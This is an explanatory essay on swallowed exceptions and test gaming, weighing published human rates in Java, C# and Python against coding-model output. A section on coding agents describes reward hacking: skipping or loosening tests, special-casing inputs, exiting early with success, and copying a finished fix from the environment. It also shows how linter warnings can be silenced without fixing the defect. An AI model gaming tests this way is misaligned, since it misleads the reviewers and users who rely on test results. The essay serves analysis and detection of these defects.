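# Swallowed errors and gamed tests: what human programmers did first, and what coding models add

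## The two defects and the question to be judged

A swallowed error is an error that a program catches and then hides, so that neither the caller (the code that asked for the work) nor the user learns of it. Test gaming is getting a test to pass without the behaviour that the test exists to check. Reviewers complain of both in code that large language models write, but both are older than those models. Human programmers also hide errors and switch off inconvenient tests, and researchers have counted how often they do so in Java, C# and Python projects.

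A reviewer who finds one of these defects in model-written code therefore also has to judge whether people introduce it about as often as models do, whether people introduce it but less often, or whether nobody has documented people introducing it in ordinary work.

### Exceptions and handlers

When a running program cannot do something, such as open a file that does not exist, it raises an exception, a signal that stops normal execution at that point. The exception passes from the function where it arose to the function that called it, then to that function's caller, and so on. If no code on the way catches it, the program stops with an error message.

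To catch an exception, a programmer puts the lines that might raise it in a try block and writes a handler after the block, which begins with `except` in Python and `catch` in Java and C#. According to the *Errors and Exceptions* chapter of the Python documentation, Python runs the lines in the try block, and if one of them raises an exception, it skips the rest of the block and compares the exception's type with the type named in the handler. If they match, the handler runs and the program continues after it. Otherwise, the exception passes to any enclosing try statement.

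Suppose a bank keeps each customer's daily spending limit in a small text file, and a customer who has never chosen a limit has no file. The shortest way to read the limit lets every error through:

```python
def read_limit(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        return int(f.read())
```

If the file is missing, or holds something other than a whole number, the caller gets an exception. That is respectable code, but it treats a customer without a file as a failure, which the bank does not want. A version that handles the error properly deals with that one expected case and leaves a record:

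```python
def read_limit(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return int(f.read())
    except FileNotFoundError:
        log.info("no limit file at %s, using the default", path)
        return 500
```

Here is the same function with the error swallowed:

```python
def read_limit(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return int(f.read())
    except Exception:
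        return 500
```

In Python the type `Exception` matches almost everything that can go wrong. Take a customer who wanted a limit of 50 and whose file, through a slip, holds a 5 and a capital letter O. The proper version raises an error and somebody repairs the file. The swallowing version sets the limit at 500, leaves no trace, and goes on doing so until the customer notices the spending. (Swallowing takes several other forms, down to a handler with nothing in it.)

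The two versions with a try block differ by a couple of lines and return the same number when the file is missing, so a handler alone is poor evidence of a defect. Python programmers in particular write many try blocks as a matter of style, assuming that a value exists and catching the exception if it does not. They call this habit *easier to ask for forgiveness than permission*. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026), a study of exceptions in running Python code, found one method in which 2,729 of 2,731 calls raised `KeyError`, the exception for a missing dictionary entry. The study criticized such blocks for being slow.

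The Python documentation advises programmers to name the types of exception they expect as specifically as possible and to let unexpected ones pass upward. It says the common pattern for a handler that must catch everything is to record the exception and then raise it again. *PEP 20*, a short list of Python's design maxims, gives the rule in two lines: "Errors should never pass silently. Unless explicitly silenced." The exemption matters as much as the rule, because a programmer may have a good reason to discard an error and may have written that reason down.

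Too much protection is also a problem. In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding models, developers said they would accept unchanged 38% of the runs that contained such work, compared with 78% of the runs that didn't. The runs with unnecessary work may also have had other faults, so that work may not explain the whole gap.

### Why Java is a special case

Java, unlike C# and Python, has checked exceptions. A method (Java's word for a function inside a class) that might raise one must either catch it or declare it in its heading with the word `throws`. Code that does neither will not compile, as Oracle's Java tutorial explains. A missing file raises a checked exception, while programming mistakes, such as using an empty reference, raise unchecked exceptions, which are exempt from the rule. According to the Java Language Specification's *Compile-Time Checking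 of Exceptions*, the check is meant to reduce the number of exceptions that programs fail to handle properly.

Checked exceptions can lead programmers to hide errors instead of handling them. A programmer in a hurry can satisfy the compiler with `catch (IOException e) { }`, which catches the error and does nothing. Anders Hejlsberg, who led the design of C#, said in *The Trouble with Checked Exceptions* (Venners and Eckel, 2003) that more times than he could count, he had seen people write the empty handler, mean to come back to it, and never do so. Others declare `throws Exception` on every method, which lets everything through and defeats the feature. Hejlsberg's team left checked exceptions out of C#, and Microsoft's *Exceptions (C# vs Java)* confirms that C# lacks them. PEP 484, Python's proposal for type annotations, also has no syntax for listing the exceptions a function raises, and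 recommends putting them in the function's written description.

Hejlsberg was defending his own design, and his evidence is anecdotal. Still, the difference matters for any count of swallowed errors. A Java programmer may write an empty handler only because the code would not compile without one, whereas Python never requires a try block. The rate of swallowed errors in Java projects is therefore a doubtful baseline for judging a model's Python.

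### Tests, and four ways to make one pass

An automated test is a short piece of code that runs another piece of code and compares the result with the right answer. This comparison is called an assertion, and the test fails if it is false. Teams usually run their tests through continuous integration. Fowler's *Continuous Integration* describes this as a practice in which team members merge their work at least daily and an automated build, including tests, verifies each merge. The criteria in a checklist with the same title, *Continuous Integration*, include whether every change triggers a run of the tests and whether the team typically repairs a broken build within ten minutes. This standard is sensible, but it also creates pressure, because there are quicker ways to clear a failure than repairing the code.

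Say the bank charges 2% on each payment, with a minimum fee of 1. A programmer forgets the minimum:

```python
def fee(amount):
    return amount * 0.02

def test_minimum_fee():
    assert fee(10) == 1
```

The function returns 0.2 for a payment of 10, and the test fails. Any one of these four edits clears the failure:

```python
# Fix the code
def fee(amount):
    return max(1, amount * 0.02)

# Skip the test
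@pytest.mark.skip
def test_minimum_fee():
    assert fee(10) == 1

# Loosen the assertion
def test_minimum_fee():
    assert fee(10) >= 0

# Special-case the input
def fee(amount):
    if amount == 10:
        return 1
    return amount * 0.02
```

Only the fix gives customers the right fee. The skip marker (here from pytest, a widely used Python testing tool) keeps the test in the project but stops it from running, so the build succeeds without it. The loosened test still runs, but it would accept a fee of 0.2, zero or a million. Special-casing leaves the test unchanged and writes the expected answer into the program, so the fee is 1 on a payment of 10 but still 0.4 on a payment of 20.

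A check with a payment of 20 would expose the special case. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of test gaming, uses this idea by removing a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the model that they exist. A general solution should pass the removed cases, while one written to fit the visible cases will probably fail some of them.

Skipping or changing a test can be legitimate. If the bank abolishes its minimum fee, the old assertion is wrong and someone should change it. Some tests are flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, and a team may reasonably skip one until it finds the cause. Judging such an edit therefore often requires knowing the reason for it.

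### Coding agents and how people score them

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) lists debugging, patching, restructuring code and writing tests among its uses, and notes that as agents take over the work, people focus more on monitoring it. Agents often submit their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting.

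Developers of agents use automated tests to tell which attempts succeeded, because there are far more attempts than people could read. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. Task builders find a problem report in a public project, along with the change that fixed it. They restore the project to its state before the fix and give the agent the report. After the agent attempts a fix, they run tests that fail on the old code and pass on the code with the original fix. The test results can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

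Passing those tests only approximates a correct fix, and training reinforces a trick that passes them as much as a real solution. *Coding or Cheating?* lists known tricks such as altering or deleting tests, special-casing their inputs, and making the program exit early with a signal of success. It examines a subtler trick, in which the agent finds the finished fix in its working environment. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that a patch obtained this way passes the tests even though the agent did no legitimate debugging. The submitted code may be identical to an honest fix, so a reviewer could tell the difference only from a record of the agent's steps.

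### Shared, amplified or new

A defect is *shared* if people introduce it about as often as models do. It is *amplified* if people introduce it but models do so more often. It is *new* if no human precedent is documented in ordinary development. Each verdict applies to one kind of defect, in one language, for particular models. A general verdict on "code quality" is close to useless, because the comparison changes with the model and the defects counted. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), the human-written Python had 429,247 defects, more than the code from ChatGPT or DeepSeek-Coder and fewer than the code from Qwen-Coder. Without one set of violations, the human total fell to about 227,000, roughly level with ChatGPT's.

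For a verdict of shared, the evidence must include a human rate and a model rate with the same unit underneath. "Ten percent of handlers" and "ten percent of projects" are different quantities, and the second can be large when the first is tiny. The two rates must also be close, in a sample big enough to have revealed a gap. Take some invented figures: 5 of 100 human handlers swallow an error, and 8 of 100 model handlers do. Researchers often compare such figures with an odds ratio, which divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other, so that 1 means no difference:

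(8 / 92) ÷ (5 / 95) ≈ 1.65

If each handler counts as an independent case, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 5.2. The data are consistent with models swallowing errors half as readily as people or five times as readily, so "no significant difference" would not support a verdict of "shared". With counts of 500 and 800 out of 10,000, the ratio is the same but the interval narrows to about 1.5 to 1.9, so the verdict is "amplified".

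Calling a defect amplified also requires a matched comparison, in which people and models wrote code for the same task, or in the same project and period. Otherwise the gap may come from differences in the work rather than in who did it. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) illustrates this by taking human and agent solutions to the same initial task, then having an agent build the same next change on each.

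The choice of human code matters too. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) compared Java programs from four models with human reference solutions and counted code smells, which are signs of poor design that need not be bugs. The models' code had 63.34% more smells on average, ranging from 42.28% more for Falcon to 84.97% more for Codex. But the reference solutions came from textbooks and highly scored answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. People polish such code, so the gap might well be smaller against their everyday work. The four models are also several generations old.

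"New" is the hardest verdict to support, because somebody must have looked for the human version where it would turn up, with a method able to detect it, and found nothing. A survey of finished code, for example, cannot establish that people never copy a fix out of a project's history, because the copying leaves no mark in the code. Even then, one good study of people doing the same thing in ordinary development would overturn the verdict.

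### What a rate leaves open about causes

Language models learn first from enormous amounts of text, including public code that people wrote, and then go through further training, which may include rewards for passing tests. The rate of a defect alone doesn't show which stage caused it. Even if models swallow errors as often as people do, they may not have learned to do so from people.

Similar rates are consistent with imitation but do not prove it. Java's catch-or-declare rule applies to code written by models and people alike, and it could lead both to write empty handlers without any copying. Paul and colleagues found that the quality of model code on a given topic or level of difficulty was highly correlated with the quality of human code there. Imitation would produce that pattern, but so would the fact that some tasks are hard for both people and models. Paul and colleagues similarly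 criticize the lack of causal analysis in earlier work, which found that the same smells were most frequent in training data and in model output.

A higher rate does not show its cause either. The excess might come from the training data, if that data contained more bad code than the human sample used for comparison. It might also come from later training, if hiding an error helped a program pass its tests. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change one stage of training, keep the rest fixed, and measure the rate again.

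In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to remove code smells from a large collection of Python functions, then further trained two existing models on the cleaned version. Smells in the models' output fell by 79.6% for DeepSeek-V2 and 83.1% for Qwen-Coder. This shows that training data can change the rate of smells, which comparing rates alone could not establish. The experiment does not show where the smells originally came from, because further training on clean code might suppress a habit whatever its source. It also has little to do with swallowed errors, since about two thirds of the smells in the original collection were breaches of naming conventions. The nearest category to an empty handler, blocks containing only a placeholder, made up 2,446 of roughly 203,000 smells and appeared only six times in 3,000 functions written by three other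 models.

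## Recognising a swallowed error

A count of swallowed errors depends on which handlers are included. Counting only empty handlers gives a smaller total than also counting those that write to a log or return an empty value. A judge therefore needs definitions before looking at any rate.

A useful set comes from de Pádua and Shang (2017), who drew up a list of 19 anti-patterns (common practices that experts advise against) for *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns*. They took the patterns from earlier research and practitioners' advice, then searched for them in 16 open-source Java and C# projects. The list has three groups:

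- Four *flow* patterns concern the match between the exceptions that a try block can raise and those that its handler catches.
- Thirteen *handler* patterns concern the handler alone.
- Two *throws* patterns concern the exceptions that a Java method declares in its heading, so they do not arise in C#.

Most of the 19 patterns do not hide errors. Both throws patterns pass the error to the caller, but with a declaration that is too vague or too long. "Unhandled exceptions" means that a handler misses some of the exceptions that could reach it, so those errors escape instead of being swallowed. Several handler patterns, such as logging an error and then raising it again, mainly add clutter.

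### The seven patterns that matter here

| Pattern | Example | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Catch and do nothing | `catch (IOException e) { }` | Nobody learns of it, and the program carries on after the handler. |
| Incomplete implementation | `catch (IOException e) { /* TODO */ }` | The same, except that a comment marked TODO or FIXME shows that somebody meant to do more. |
| Dummy handler | `catch (IOException e) { log.warn("read failed", e); }` | The log holds a record, but the caller gets no signal. |
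| Catch and return null | `catch (IOException e) { return null; }` | The caller gets an empty value and no reason for it. |
| Log and return null | `catch (IOException e) { log.warn("read failed", e); return null; }` | The caller gets an empty value, and the reason is in the log. |
| Catch generic | `catch (Exception e) { return null; }` | Errors that the programmer never thought of get the same treatment as expected ones. |
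| Over-catch | `catch (IOException e) { return null; }`, around code that can raise several kinds of `IOException` | Different failures become indistinguishable. |

One handler can match several rows, so the percentages that de Pádua and Shang measured for the separate patterns can't be added together. The example for "catch generic" also returns null and probably over-catches. The last two rows are only warning signs, because a handler that catches everything, records it and raises it again hides nothing.

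Dummy handlers, which only display or log some information, are the hardest to classify. If the message appears on the user's screen, the user knows about the failure and the error isn't swallowed. If it goes into a log file, an engineer may find it later, but the calling code continues as if the work had succeeded. Under the definition used here, that is a swallowed error, though a milder case than an empty handler. A study that leaves out dummy handlers will report a lower rate than one that includes them, even if the programmers behave the same way.

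The list of thirteen handler patterns can also miss a silent fallback, such as the handler `catch (IOException e) { return 500; }` in a Java version of the bank's spending limit. This handler isn't empty, doesn't return null, writes no log and names a specific exception type. Unless it happens to over-catch, it matches none of the patterns, and a human rate built from the list would leave it out.

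### Reading the handler and tracing the exceptions

A tool can detect six of the seven patterns from the handler's text alone. It parses the source code into a tree, finds each handler, and checks the exception type it names and the statements inside. This takes little computation and works on a fragment of a program.

Over-catch needs more. Here is the Java limit in full, with the limit stored as a binary number:

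```java
int readLimit(String path) {
    try (var in = new DataInputStream(new FileInputStream(path))) {
        return in.readInt();
    } catch (IOException e) {
        return 500;
    }
}
```

`IOException` is broader than it looks. Opening a missing file raises `FileNotFoundException`, reading a truncated file raises `EOFException`, and both are kinds of `IOException`, so a customer with no file and a customer with a damaged file both get 500. The handler doesn't show this, so a reader has to find out what each call in the try block can raise.

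De Pádua and Shang automated that search. Their tool collected the possible exceptions from explicit `throw` statements, documentation in the code, the documentation of outside libraries and, in Java only, type information that the parser resolves. It then compared them with the types that each handler catches. In the worst case, 43 exception flows ended in one over-catching handler. They acknowledge that missing documentation may have affected the results.

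Swallowed errors are harder still to recognise in Python, because its functions do not declare the exceptions they raise. A reviewer mostly has to trace them by hand, reading the documentation of every call between `try` and `except`. This is tolerable for one handler, but it is a good reason to keep try blocks short.

### What the everyday checks find

Programmers rarely trace exceptions. They rely mostly on linters, which check source code for suspicious patterns without running it, and on similar analysis tools such as GitHub's CodeQL. The common rules in both check only the exception handler.

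Some rules look for empty handlers. GitHub's *Poor error handling* describes a CodeQL rule for C# that treats an empty handler as normally a mistake or bad practice, because the C# compiler never requires one. Its example is a program that tries to give up its administrator privileges, fails, ignores the failure and keeps running with them. GitHub's *Empty except* covers the same defect in Python and adds that an empty block may mean the programmer intended to handle the exception but never wrote the code. Ruff, a Python linter from Astral, has one rule for handlers that contain only `pass`, Python's do-nothing statement (*try-except-pass (S110)*), and another for loops that skip to the next item after an error (*try-except-continue (S112)*).

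Other rules check which exception type is caught. A bare `except:`, which names no type, catches even the exception that Python raises when a user presses Ctrl-C, so the program may not stop. Pylint flags it as *bare-except / W0702*, and flake8 and Ruff flag it as E722. The rules differ on the next widest type, `except Exception:`. Pylint's advice for W0702 is to use it to catch every program error, but Pylint's *broad-exception-caught / W0718* warns against doing so. In flake8, E722 allows it, and a project that wants to forbid it has to install an extension, as elijahandrews explains in *flake8-blind-except*.

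Ruff's version of that extension is Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)*. It flags a handler for `Exception` or `BaseException` unless the handler raises the exception again or logs it. Until recently most projects had to switch such rules on themselves. The release of July 2026 raised the number of rules that Ruff enables by default from 59 to 413, according to Astral. Willison (2026), in *Ruff v0.16.0*, describes how automated checks on his Python projects then began to fail. One of the warnings was a BLE001 in a test file for his `sqlite-utils` library, on a handler of this shape:

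```python
try:
    db.execute("select * from pragma_function_list()")
    return True
except Exception:
    return False
```

The code checks whether the database has a certain feature, and `False` is a sensible result if it doesn't. The handler would also return `False` if the connection had closed or the query contained a typing mistake. So the warning is fair, but the harm is probably small, and the rule can't take that into account.

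### What they miss

The largest blind spot is the silent fallback with a narrow type. Suppose someone repairs the bank's Python function so that it satisfies every rule above:

```python
def read_limit(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return int(f.read())
    except (FileNotFoundError, ValueError):
        return 500
```

The handler names two specific exceptions and isn't empty, so no linter flags it. But Python raises `ValueError` when the file contains a 5 and a letter O, so the customer who wanted a limit of 50 gets 500 again. BLE001 flagged the earlier version only because `except Exception` was too broad. A programmer or model who responds to that warning by listing the likely exceptions can make it disappear without fixing the defect.

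Logging is a second way to get a swallowed error past BLE001. The rule accepts a broad handler that logs the exception, and since the July release it also accepts the less urgent logging methods. That makes sense when somebody reads the log, but a broad handler can also record the error as a minor message, return a made-up value, and still pass the check.

A comment can also suppress a rule's warning. By default, Checkstyle's *EmptyCatchBlock* rule for Java allows an empty handler that contains any comment, even just "ignore" or a TODO, so the "incomplete implementation" pattern passes. A team can configure the rule to require a particular form of comment.

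A program can also hide a failure without an exception handler. In Python, `settings.get("limit", 500)` returns 500 whether the setting is missing or somebody has misspelt its name. Any rule that looks for `except` will miss this line.

### When swallowing is right

The textbook rule against empty handlers is strict. In *Challenging Analytical Knowledge On Exception-Handling*, Monperrus, Germain de Montauzan and colleagues (2014) tested it and five other standard recommendations against 32 Java packages, including the Tomcat web server, the Lucene search library and the compiler core of the Eclipse programming environment. They converted the source code into searchable trees and counted handlers by their text.

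All 32 packages contained empty handlers, which made up 423 of 1,430 handlers (30%) in Eclipse's compiler core and 309 of 2,348 (13%) in Tomcat. All 32 also caught `Exception` somewhere, and 25 caught the broader `Throwable`. In Tomcat, 475 handlers (20%) caught `Exception`.

Monperrus and colleagues then read dozens of the empty handlers, chosen at random, and described several uses that they considered good design:

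- **Default values.** A program sets a port number, tries to load another from a configuration file, and keeps the first if that fails.
- **Alternative strategies.** A program prepares a basic method, then tries to set up a better one, and keeps the basic one if the better one is unavailable.
- **Resilience.** One failed task, such as a single request to a server, should not bring down the whole application.
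- **Turning an exception into a return value.** Rhino, a JavaScript engine written in Java, tries to load a class, catches four named exceptions in empty handlers, and returns null.

They found one further use for generic catches. A Tomcat method wraps 39 lines in a try block, catches `Exception`, and raises a `JasperException` with the original inside it. The caller then needs to handle only one exception type, and no error is swallowed, so a linter would be wrong to flag this catch.

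Their revised rule is to consider an empty handler "when the global application state is correct", meaning that the program can safely continue. This is a better test than counting statements, but the evidence for how often real handlers pass it is weak. They did not report what share of the handlers they read was justified, and part of their argument is that respected developers write such code, which shows only that it is common among good programmers.

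Their own example of a default value catches `Exception`, so the port stays at its default when the configuration file is missing, as intended, but also when the port in the file is mistyped. In the second case the program runs on a port the operator didn't ask for and is not in a sound condition. Catching a narrower exception type would have separated the two cases. Similarly, *try except pass*, from the documentation of the Python security checker Bandit, says that the rare cases where suppressing an error is desirable typically involve a specific exception type.

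A written reason also helps. Monperrus and colleagues note that Joshua Bloch, whose book *Effective Java* is the source of much of the strict advice, may accept an empty handler if a comment explains why it is appropriate, so they counted comments. All 423 empty handlers in Eclipse's compiler core had one, compared with 43 of 118 in iText, a PDF library. But a comment doesn't always give a reason, and one they print from another part of Eclipse reads only "ignore".

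Python's standard case of legitimate swallowing is the optional import. A program can use an extra package if the user has installed it and manage without it otherwise:

```python
try:
    import yaml
except ImportError:
    yaml = None
```

Pylint's warning about broad handlers gives code of this form as the correct version. The handler names an expected condition, the absence of the package, and later code can check whether `yaml` is `None` before using it. `except Exception` would also hide other failures during the import, including an error message that told the user what to install. Even the recommended version can hide a fault, because a package that is installed but damaged can also raise `ImportError`. If the user explicitly asks for a feature that needs the package, the program should therefore report that the package is unavailable instead of quietly doing something else.

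### Five handlers

Suppose a model has written these five handlers for the bank.

```python
# 1
try:
    send_receipt(payment)
except Exception:
    pass

# 2
try:
    rate = fetch_rate("EUR", "USD")
except ConnectionError:
    rate = 1.0

# 3
try:
    history = load_history(customer)
except Exception:
    logging.error("history failed", exc_info=True)
    history = []

# 4
try:
    os.remove(temp_file)
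except FileNotFoundError:
    pass  # already gone, which is the aim

# 5: LedgerError covers both NoSuchAccount and LedgerOffline
def balance(account):
    try:
        return ledger.balance(account)
    except LedgerError:
        return None
```

Handler 1 is both "catch and do nothing" and "catch generic", and the common rules flag it. Letting the payment go through when the receipt fails may be reasonable, but if the handler hides the error, a bug that stopped every receipt would leave no trace. Logging the error would fix most of this problem.

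Handler 2 is the most dangerous, yet it breaks none of the rules described here. When the connection drops, the bank converts euros to dollars one for one. This is a silent fallback, because the handler catches a narrow exception type and returns a plausible value without recording that the value is invented. The code should raise the error, or use the last known rate and mark it as old.

Handler 3 satisfies BLE001 because it logs the exception in full. An engineer can find out what happened, but the customer sees an empty page and may conclude that there were no payments. The handler still swallows the error by the definition used here, and a judge who counts it should record it separately from handler 1.

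Handler 4 is the defensible one. The program needs the file to be gone, and it is gone whether or not this call removed it. If the operating system blocks the deletion, Python raises a different exception, which the handler does not catch. A count of empty handlers based only on their text would still group it with handler 1.

Handler 5 is the Python form of "catch and return null", and you can't tell from its code alone whether it is defensible. Returning `None` might be reasonable for an account that doesn't exist, if callers know to expect it. But `LedgerError` also covers an offline ledger, so the handler over-catches, and a customer with money in the bank can appear to have no account. Catching `NoSuchAccount` instead would make this handler defensible too.

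## Measuring how often people swallow errors in Java, C# and Python

In published counts, 5% to 20% of the handlers in human-written Java code are empty. The range is wide partly because researchers chose different projects and partly because of how they calculated the share. Including handlers that only print or log the error raises the share in the largest collection to about a third. The C# figures come from fewer projects, and the Python figures described below are raw counts, not rates.

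### Java across GitHub

In 2016, three teams published counts of swallowed errors in Java code. All three used Boa, a research tool that stores public repositories in parsed form so that one query can search millions of files.

*Examining Programmer Practices for Locally Handling Exceptions*, by Kery, Le Goues and Myers, gives the clearest count. Of the 12,254,679 handlers examined, 1,515,523, or 12.4%, contained no statements. Another 10% only printed the stack trace (the list of calls that led to the error), and at least 10% only wrote to a log. If all three kinds count as swallowing, the rate rises from 12.4% to about 32%.

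Another 5% of the handlers contained only a `return`. Half of the returned values were `null` or `false`, and the researchers couldn't classify the rest automatically. A silent fallback such as `return 500` would be in the unclassified half, so this count doesn't show how common such fallbacks are.

Boa discards comments, so a handler containing only a comment that gives a good reason for ignoring the error counts as empty. Kery and colleagues also left out test classes, which hold about 4 million more try blocks, because a test may reasonably catch an exception and do nothing about it.

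Nakshatri, Hegde and Thandra searched over 600,000 Java projects and got a higher figure. Wilson (2016), reviewing their paper in *Java Exception Handling*, reported that 20% of handlers did nothing. *Ignore Checked Exceptions, All the Cool Devs Are Doing It*, a summary for programmers on Java Code Geeks, reports that "20% of the total (6,172,462) catch blocks are empty". The 6.2 million could be all the handlers or only the empty ones. It is probably all of them, because 6.2 million empty handlers would imply about 31 million in total, roughly twice what Kery and colleagues would have had with the test classes included. But that means Nakshatri's team counted only half as many handlers as Kery's did with the same tool, and it is unclear which ones they left out. If their 20% includes test code, that would also raise it. For a judge who needs one figure for Java on GitHub, 12.4% is the safer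 choice.

The third study, *How Developers Use Exception Handling in Java?* by Asaduzzaman, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues, covered 274,000 projects by 320,000 developers. Generic catches were the most frequent of the five bad practices it looked for, and ignored exceptions came second. This order agrees with Kery and colleagues, who found that `Exception` made up 26% of all exceptions caught. The study doesn't show what share of handlers ignore exceptions, because it charts the number of examples without giving the total number of handlers. It also counts an empty `finally` block, which runs whether or not an error occurs, as an ignored exception.

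### Nine Java projects and five averages

A single figure for all of GitHub doesn't show how much projects differ. De Pádua and Shang published the number of handlers in each project and the share that match each anti-pattern. In Eclipse JDT Core, the Java compiler and related tools inside the Eclipse programming environment, 517 of the 1,655 handlers (31.24%) are empty.

| Java project | Handlers | Empty | Share |
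|---|---|---|---|
| Hadoop YARN | 1,529 | 39 | 2.55% |
| Hadoop MapReduce | 367 | 11 | 3.00% |
| Hadoop HDFS | 586 | 19 | 3.24% |
| Guava | 317 | 15 | 4.73% |
| Hadoop Common | 1,144 | 56 | 4.90% |
| Spring Framework | 2,301 | 183 | 7.95% |
| Elasticsearch | 408 | 43 | 10.54% |
| Apache Ant | 1,139 | 134 | 11.76% |
| Eclipse JDT Core | 1,655 | 517 | 31.24% |
| All nine | 9,446 | 1,017 | 10.77% |

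The median of the nine shares is 4.9%. Of all 9,446 handlers combined, 10.8% are empty. This pooled rate is more than twice the median because JDT Core has 18% of the handlers but 51% of the empty ones. Without JDT Core, the pooled rate is 500 of 7,791, or 6.4%.

The median has a weakness too, because Hadoop, a system for storing and processing data across many computers, takes up four of the nine rows, and all four are among the five lowest shares. If the four parts count as one project, its share is 125 of 3,626 handlers (3.4%), and the median of the resulting six projects rises to 9.2%.

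Now suppose a model leaves 8% of its Java handlers empty. The figure is invented, but a judge could easily meet one like it. The verdict depends on the human average:

| Human average | Rate | Odds ratio for a model at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the nine rows | 4.9% | 1.7 |
| Pooled, without JDT Core | 6.4% | 1.3 |
| Mean of the nine shares | 8.9% | 0.9 |
| Median, with Hadoop as one project | 9.2% | 0.9 |
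| Pooled, all nine | 10.8% | 0.7 |

Compared with the first row, the model seems to write empty handlers more often than people do, but compared with the last row, it seems to do better than people. Nobody has falsified anything, and all five human rates come from the same published table.

The pooled rate is the chance that a handler picked at random from the whole sample is empty, and the median is the rate in a typical project. Here the pooled rate mostly reflects one team's habits, although it seems the natural comparison for a model's rate calculated by pooling every handler the model wrote. The 30% that Monperrus and colleagues found in Eclipse's compiler core seems to come from an earlier version of the same code, and all of those empty handlers had comments. A judge who accepts a written reason for an empty handler, and has checked that the comments give reasons, might exclude many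 of those 517.

It makes sense to report the range (2.6% to 31.2%) next to any average and to check where the model's rate falls within it. The invented model's rate of 8% would be close to Spring's and unremarkable among these nine. A rate of 40% would be higher than all nine.

### C# has fewer handlers and more catch-alls

De Pádua and Shang also covered seven C# projects with 2,351 handlers. The table gives both averages for five of the patterns, calculated from each project's shares.

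| Pattern | Java median | Java pooled | C# median | C# pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty handler | 4.9% | 10.8% | 10.6% | 14.6% |
| Only logs or displays the error | 7.8% | 7.7% | 13.4% | 17.0% |
| Returns null | 4.2% | 5.5% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Generic catch | 17.6% | 17.3% | 76.2% | 66.6% |
| Over-catch | 19.9% | 21.4% | 33.3% | 38.7% |

A handler can't both be empty and log something, so the first two rows can be added together. In the pooled figures, at least 18.5% of the Java handlers and 31.6% of the C# handlers give the caller no signal of the error.

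The largest gap between C# and Java is in generic catches. De Pádua and Shang give the C# median as 74.3% in their text, but the percentages in their table give 76.2%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison, because even the lowest C# project, at about 45%, is well above the highest Java project, at 33.8%.

De Pádua and Shang suggest, though they did not test it, that Java's catch-or-declare rule may explain the gap, because popular Java editors help programmers comply by proposing the specific exception type. When a programmer adds a call that reads a file, for instance, the editor suggests `IOException`. A C# programmer writing a handler has less prompting to name a particular type.

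Their own counts lend it some support. Dividing handlers by lines of code gives about 6 handlers per thousand lines in Java and 1 in C#. Generic handlers alone come to about 1.0 per thousand lines in Java and 0.7 in C#. So C# programmers in this sample wrote generic handlers no more often than Java programmers did, but wrote far fewer specific ones, as one would expect if the Java compiler and editor were prompting those.

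More surprisingly, C# has a higher share of empty handlers than Java by both averages, even though Java's catch-or-declare rule can push a hurried programmer into writing one. The difference in medians is shaky, because it nearly disappears when Hadoop is counted as a single project (9.2% against 10.6%).

Cabral and Marques had already found in 2007 that empty handlers made up a smaller share of handlers in Java than in .NET, Microsoft's platform for C# and related languages. They compared 16 programs from each platform and concluded that checked exceptions had little or no influence on whether programmers left a handler empty. They sorted the handlers by reading them, which Kery and colleagues acknowledge gives fuller descriptions than an automatic count.

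The share of handlers that are empty doesn't support that conclusion by itself. A rule that forces people to write handlers adds empty ones and many ordinary ones, so the empty share can fall while the number of empty handlers in a program rises.

### What the count is divided by

The same empty handlers give different rates when counted against different units. The numbers of try blocks come from de Pádua and Shang's *Revisiting Exception Handling Practices with Exception Flow Analysis* (2017), a companion study of the same 16 projects.

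| Unit | Java | C# |
|---|---|---|
| Empty handlers per 100 handlers | 10.8 | 14.6 |
| Empty handlers per 100 try blocks | 12.8 | 15.8 |
| Empty handlers per 1,000 lines of code | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Projects with at least one | 9 of 9 | 7 of 7 |

A larger share of handlers are empty in C#, but Java has more than four times as many empty handlers per line. One C# project, a Google library with 628,000 lines and only 30 handlers, exaggerates the per-line gap. Without it, C#'s per-line figure is 0.21, still a third of Java's.

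The rate per handler measures the quality of the error handling that people wrote, and the rate per line measures how many swallowed errors a maintainer will meet in a given amount of code. The two rates can also give different rankings when a judge compares a model with people in one language. Suppose a model wraps nearly everything in try blocks, most of them unnecessary but decently written. Few of its handlers would swallow errors, but its code could still contain more swallowed errors per thousand lines than the human code it replaced. Anyone judging a coding model should therefore have both rates.

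The share of projects with at least one empty handler is nearly useless here, since all 16 projects contain empty handlers, as did all 32 packages that Monperrus and colleagues examined. Size alone produces this result. If each handler had an independent 10% chance of being empty, a program with 5 handlers would contain at least one empty handler 41% of the time, and a program with 100 handlers would almost always contain one. So a model that writes empty handlers in half of its short scripts can't be excused on the grounds that every human project contains them.

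Units also change unnoticed when one writer repeats another's result. Wilson reports from Nakshatri's paper that most programmers simply catch `Exception` or `Throwable` "(84%)" instead of anything more specific. According to Java Code Geeks, 84% is the share of methods catching `Throwable` that caught none of its subclasses, and the figure for `Exception` is 78%. Both are shares of methods that already had a broad handler and don't show how many methods had one, so the 84% isn't comparable to the 26% from Kery and colleagues.

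Cabral and Marques used yet another unit, the action. A handler that logged an error, closed a connection and exited added three to the total, while an empty handler added one. This lowers the empty share: if 20 of 100 handlers are empty and the other 80 perform two actions each, the empty ones make up 20% of handlers but only 20 of 180 actions, or 11%. Figures from their charts are therefore not comparable with shares of handlers from any later study.

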